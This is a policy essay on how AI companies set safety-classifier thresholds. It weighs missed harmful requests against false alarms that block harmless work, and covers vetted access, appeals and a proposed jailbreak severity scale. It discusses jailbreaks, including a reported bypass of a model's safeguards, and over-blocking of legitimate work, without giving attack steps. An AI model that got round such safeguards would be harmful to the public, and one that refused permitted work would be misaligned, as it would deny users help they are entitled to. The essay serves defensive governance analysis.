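A company can also ask people how likely harm would have to be before they would block a request. Somebody who answers "1 in 1,001" accepts 1,000 false alarms to avoid one miss. The two methods will often give different answers, so the company should use both, show people where their answers conflict and let them revise those answers. It should ask the people who suffer from each error as well as its own staff, then publish the range of answers, the number it chose and its reasons.

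A company that never does this still has a cost ratio, which its staff can estimate from the requests that score just above the threshold. If one in 500 of those is harmful, the company is accepting 499 false alarms to avoid one more miss. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, one can also calculate the implied ratio N from d' and c:

N = [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × e^(−d'c)

With the hypothetical figures given earlier for Anthropic's August update to its biology classifier, this formula shows how much the weight Anthropic gives a miss may have changed. If a looser threshold produced the whole fall in blocks, that weight is now about one 75th of what it was. If detection improved just enough to keep the miss rate constant, the weight fell to about a third. Neither result depends on the base rate, as long as it stayed the same.

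### When people disagree about the costs

People will rarely agree on one value of N, but they may not need to. For any value, one can calculate the net benefit of a threshold:

net benefit = harmful requests caught − (harmless requests blocked / N)

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced this measure in 2006 as part of decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether a medical test would improve doctors' decisions. They calculate it per patient and plot it across the range of weights that reasonable people might give one error relative to the other. The table shows the measure for three values of N, using the earlier example of a million requests, 100 of them harmful.

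| Policy | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d' = 3, c = 0 | 26.5 | 86.6 | 92.7 |
| d' = 3, c = −0.77 | −133.1 | 75.6 | 96.5 |
| d' = 4, c = 0 | 75.0 | 95.5 | 97.5 |
| Block everything | −899.9 | 0 | 90.0 |

With the weaker classifier, the stricter threshold is better only if N is above about 30,000. People who disagree about the exact number therefore only need to decide whether it is above or below 30,000, which is much easier. The classifier with a d' of 4 is the best of the five options for any N between about 230 and 190,000, so people whose values of N differ several hundredfold should all want the company to build it.

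Net benefit is only as reliable as the hit rate and base rate used to calculate it, and tests on easy examples of misuse inflate the hit rate.

### Capping errors or workload

A company can avoid choosing N by capping one error rate and then reducing the other as far as possible. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed this approach in the 1930s. If a company accepts blocking 1% of harmless requests, a classifier with a d' of 3 will catch 75% of harmful ones. If it instead accepts missing 1% of harmful requests, the same classifier will block 25% of harmless ones.

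A cap is easy to explain and easy for outsiders to check. But it still implies a cost ratio, which can change without anyone deciding to change it. In the million-request example, a 1% cap on false alarms implies that a miss is as bad as about 840 false alarms. If the classifier improves to a d' of 4, that figure rises to about 2,700. If harmful requests become ten times as common, it falls to 84, because the cap holds the threshold in place when the company should be tightening it.

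Staffing can also set the threshold. Suppose reviewers have time to read 10,000 flagged requests per million, and the company sets the threshold to match. The reviewers will see about 75% of the harmful requests. If traffic doubles and the company hires nobody, it has to raise the threshold, and the reviewers will see only 66%. A company has good reason not to flag more requests than its reviewers can read, but it should compare the additional harmful requests it would miss with the cost of hiring more reviewers.

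### Harms that nobody wants to price

Developers have to weigh missed attacks against false alarms, even though some people object to putting a mass-casualty attack on the same scale as a blocked homework question. False alarms can also lead to deaths if they delay a vaccine or a drug. Tetlock and Mellers observe that few politicians would admit to any tolerance for failing to predict a radiological bomb attack on an American city. Taken literally, zero tolerance would require intelligence agencies to accept unlimited false alarms. Similarly, a developer with no tolerance for biological misuse would have to block every biology question or release no model at all. Any developer that releases a model already accepts some risk of catastrophe, and publishing the ratio it uses to weigh the two errors lets other people challenge it.

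A better objection is that nobody knows N. If credible estimates run from 100,000 to a billion, the best threshold may be completely different at the two ends, and calculation can't determine which estimate to use. A company can then set a limit on misses for the most dangerous requests and weigh the two kinds of error against each other for the rest. Anthropic does something similar in cybersecurity, where it aims to block all requests for help with ransomware or sabotage but adjusts its safety margin for low-risk requests.

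A cost ratio also can't determine who should be allowed to impose the costs. Most people would let a company decide to waste ten minutes of their time, but fewer would let it decide how many innocent people the police should question for each attack prevented.

### How much should one miss move a company?

Suppose a company has seen eight serious misses in four years, so it expects two a year. Over the next three months, it sees one more. That makes nine in 4.25 years, so its estimate should rise to about 2.1 a year.

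A company with a new product might also expect two misses a year, but with much less evidence. If it gives that guess only as much weight as three months of records, the guess counts as half a miss in a quarter of a year. One miss in the next three months brings the total to 1.5 misses in half a year, which raises the estimate to three a year.

| Evidence behind the estimate of two a year | After one miss in three months | After no misses in three months |
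|---|---|---|
| Four years | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Three months | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A large reaction to a miss can be right when a company knew little about the danger beforehand. But the company should also lower its estimate of the danger after quiet periods. If it only ever raises the estimate, it will become steadily stricter even if the danger never changes.

These estimates justify fairly small threshold changes. Suppose the classifier in the million-request example starts at c = 0, and the company attributes the whole increase in misses to more harmful requests. The rise to 2.1 justifies blocking about 69,000 harmless requests instead of 67,000. The rise to 3 justifies blocking about 86,000.

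The calculation assumes that misses are independent, but when a jailbreak spreads online, one miss makes others more likely. A miss can also be worse than anyone thought possible, which is a reason to revise N as well as the rate. Old records may be weak evidence about a new model, and a company under pressure could use this as an excuse to discard them. Before the launch, the company should write down how much weight it will give them.

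### Making false alarms less harmful

A company can often make false alarms less harmful by giving different responses to different levels of suspicion. Suppose a miss does 10,000 units of harm and a wrongly blocked request does 10. A company that can only answer or block should block when the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 1,001.

The company could also fall back to a weaker model, which does one unit of harm to an honest user and prevents 80% of the harm from a dishonest one. It should then use the fallback when the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 8,001, and block only when it exceeds about 1 in 223. This protects the public from some requests that the company would have answered in full without the fallback, and gives honest users an answer to many requests that it would have blocked.

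The fallback has to work, though. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 scored zero on any task that safeguards interrupted. On most of the other tests, an Opus model completed the interrupted tasks.

Vetted access reduces false alarms by using evidence about the user as well as the request. The same request to write an exploit can come from a criminal or from a tester hired by the system's owner. Suppose one in 10,000 cybersecurity requests from the public is harmful, but only one in 100,000 from verified security staff. With a d' of 3 and an N of 10,000, the best threshold for the public blocks 6.7% of harmless requests, and the best one for verified staff blocks 1.2%. The classifier will miss 23% of harmful requests from verified staff, compared with 7% from the public, but harmful requests are only a tenth as common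 among verified staff.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since 6 October 2026. All of them cover recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently slower |
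| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

Individuals must show government identification and may have to take a live selfie. The US government helps review applications for the Specialized tier. In every tier, Anthropic bans extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic. Unsuccessful applicants can reapply after seven days.

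Vetting also produces errors. A criminal who steals a verified account gets the looser safeguards, which is presumably why Anthropic requires extra login security and makes customers frequently replace the keys that give software access to the models. A testing firm less than a year old can't join the Red Team tier without an accreditation or similar proof, however honest it is. Well-connected organisations may also get in sooner. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an earlier Mythos model, and that OpenAI was running a similar two-tier system.

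Biologists have waited longer for access. Anthropic kept blocking professional biology and drug development on its Fable models while it worked with the US government on an access programme. It had enrolled the first participants by the September launch of Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life scientists to apply. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published how many applicants either programme rejects, or how often approved users turn out to be dangerous.

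Appeals help correct the remaining mistakes. In a September email about the cybersecurity programme, Anthropic (2026) invited approved users to report suspected false alarms through a form, promised to review each block, and planned to use the reports to refine its safeguards. But nobody appeals because a model helped them do something harmful, so a company that learned only from appeals would keep loosening its threshold. Companies also need to look for misses among the requests they allowed.

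Misses are easier to find among unflagged requests that score near the threshold. In the million-request example, about one in 140,000 unflagged requests is a miss, compared with about one in 21,000 of those within half a standard deviation of the threshold. That band contains two thirds of the misses. Reviewers should still sample the rest, since a good jailbreak can make a harmful request look ordinary.

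### Agreeing on the evidence beforehand

Tetlock and Mellers want intelligence analysts to estimate probabilities and elected leaders to decide how bad each error is. They would score analysts with a rule that penalises forecasts equally for being too high or too low, so an analyst who exaggerated a threat to get attention would lose points. Leaders who cared more about misses could ask for a second score that gave misses extra weight. They could defend that weight in public, but they should not press analysts for higher estimates.

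An AI company could divide the work in the same way. The team that built a classifier would estimate how likely requests were to be harmful, and another group would decide how much worse it is to miss a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one. After a scandal, the company could still decide that misses mattered more, but it would have to say so openly instead of claiming that ordinary requests had become more suspicious.

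Tetlock and Mellers also propose that rival camps agree in advance on what would change their minds. In their example, officials who think China's intentions are defensive might accept that unexpectedly aggressive moves by its navy should reduce their confidence from 90% to 75%. Their odds of being right would fall from nine to one to three to one, so they would be conceding that such moves are three times as likely if they are wrong as if they are right. Before a launch, a company's most and least cautious staff could similarly agree on which test results would justify tightening or loosening a classifier.

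The most useful results to agree on are the two error rates for the old and new versions of a classifier. The company would publish these along with the number of requests tested. It could keep the harmful requests secret and let an outside tester check them.

Leaders may prefer to avoid choosing weights and measuring accuracy. A politician who chooses a weight has to admit that they will tolerate some missed attacks. An agency that publishes its scores may reveal that it does worse than a prediction market, and if it invites its critics to compete, they may often win. Tetlock and Mellers acknowledge that a prudent manager might therefore leave things as they are.

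### A scale for jailbreaks

On 30 June 2026, after the dispute over Amazon's bypass, Anthropic proposed a shared way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would get a score on each of four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How little effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
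- How easily can attackers find it?

SecurityBrief UK reported on a fuller draft on 3 July. In it, the four scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new gets a 0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been a serious problem, but it would score 0 today because every scanner can find the flaw.

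By Anthropic's account, weaker models could produce everything that Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, so the bypass would probably have scored 0 as well. A scale would have helped in June only if officials had accepted that account. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS four days before Anthropic's proposal, would have the government do the assessment. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. They would judge how many topics it works on, whether it keeps working through long tasks, how dangerous its results are and how many people could use it. Depending on the severity, the government's response would range from asking for a patch to cutting off public access.

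CNAS has the better answer on who should score. A developer has an interest in a low score, and a government that has just shut down a product has an interest in a high one, so both need a result that someone else can reproduce. Anthropic's draft addresses only part of this problem. It lets reviewers raise the calculated level but never lower it, which prevents a company from arguing a score down at the end. But the company still chooses the original scores, and the rule biases any later correction towards overreaction.

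The draft also doesn't specify what should happen at each severity level. Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid. For less severe ones, the scale doesn't specify how far a threshold should move or how many false alarms are acceptable.

Progress since July has been slow. Anthropic opened a channel for outsiders to report cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the channel for letting researchers publish their findings after coordinating the timing, but points out that it doesn't pay them or cover biological weapons. Most other developers exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. In September, Anthropic announced that it had found no "critical-severity jailbreak" of Fable 5.1. "Critical"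 is the draft's name for level 4, but the announcement didn't mention the scale. Apparently no finished version of the scale has come out, and no other company has publicly adopted it.

### Judging results or methods

A company also has to decide whether to judge the people who set its thresholds by their results or by whether they followed a good procedure. Many psychologists have favoured judging procedure, because people who fear blame for bad luck may think less clearly.

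Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested this in a ten-month forecasting tournament. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to one of three accountability systems. Some forecasters were accountable only for their accuracy, others for applying recommended techniques and explaining their reasoning well, and the rest equally for both. All had the same training and could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

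The table gives the error of each group's average forecast on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. Someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.5. The table also shows how often other forecasters changed their minds after reading a group member's reasoning.

| Judged on | Error | Readers who changed their forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Method | 0.33 | 10.6% |

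Judging people on accuracy produced the best forecasts, and its lead over judging them on method grew during the tournament. Individual forecasters differed from one another much less than the group averages did. Those judged on method wrote more persuasive explanations, but readers who changed their forecasts improved them by about the same amount whichever group had persuaded them.

A separate group that wasn't held accountable for anything did much worse, with an error of 0.41. Chang and colleagues didn't randomly assign people between this group and the other three, so this comparison is weaker. They also caution that the advantage of judging people on accuracy might not hold where they get less feedback.

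AI companies get plenty of feedback on false alarms and very little on misses. If managers judged a classifier team on the results they could easily see, the team would learn to block less. Testing the classifier on a fixed set of known harmful requests would give the team feedback on misses too. For dangerous-capability triggers, nobody may ever learn the right answer, so a company has little choice but to judge the method, such as whether staff ran the tests they had promised and followed the rule they had agreed on. Judging results in this experiment also meant averaging over more than a hundred questions, so the experiment doesn't support firing someone after one notorious miss.

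### What pressure would do to these commitments

A company can change or drop a voluntary rule whenever it wants. Anthropic put three new versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. It published each with the changes marked, which lets outsiders see the changes but doesn't stop the company from making them. If changes could apply only to models the company hadn't yet begun to test, it would be harder to adjust the rule to suit a particular launch.

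Lawsuits are another reason for companies not to publish how they weigh misses against false alarms. In 1973 Ford gave a US regulator an analysis that weighed an $11 improvement to each car against $200,000 for each death from burns. Critics used it against the company for decades, even though the $200,000 figure came from the regulator. A lawyer for a victim's family could do the same with an AI company's statement that one miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms. Companies probably won't publish such numbers until regulators require all of them to or courts treat a carefully chosen number as better evidence of care than no number at all.

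Governments can override any of these plans. A published cost ratio wouldn't have helped Anthropic much against the export-control order in June. Only the government could have prevented that order, by committing beforehand to a process like the one CNAS proposes. Even then, a president might ignore the process just after a real attack on a power grid.

Commitments are more likely to last if they allow for emergencies. A company could reserve the right to tighten a classifier within hours of an incident but promise to restore the old threshold after 90 days unless it publishes both error rates and a reason to keep the new one. Officials or frightened executives could still get a quick response, but they would need evidence to extend it past 90 days.
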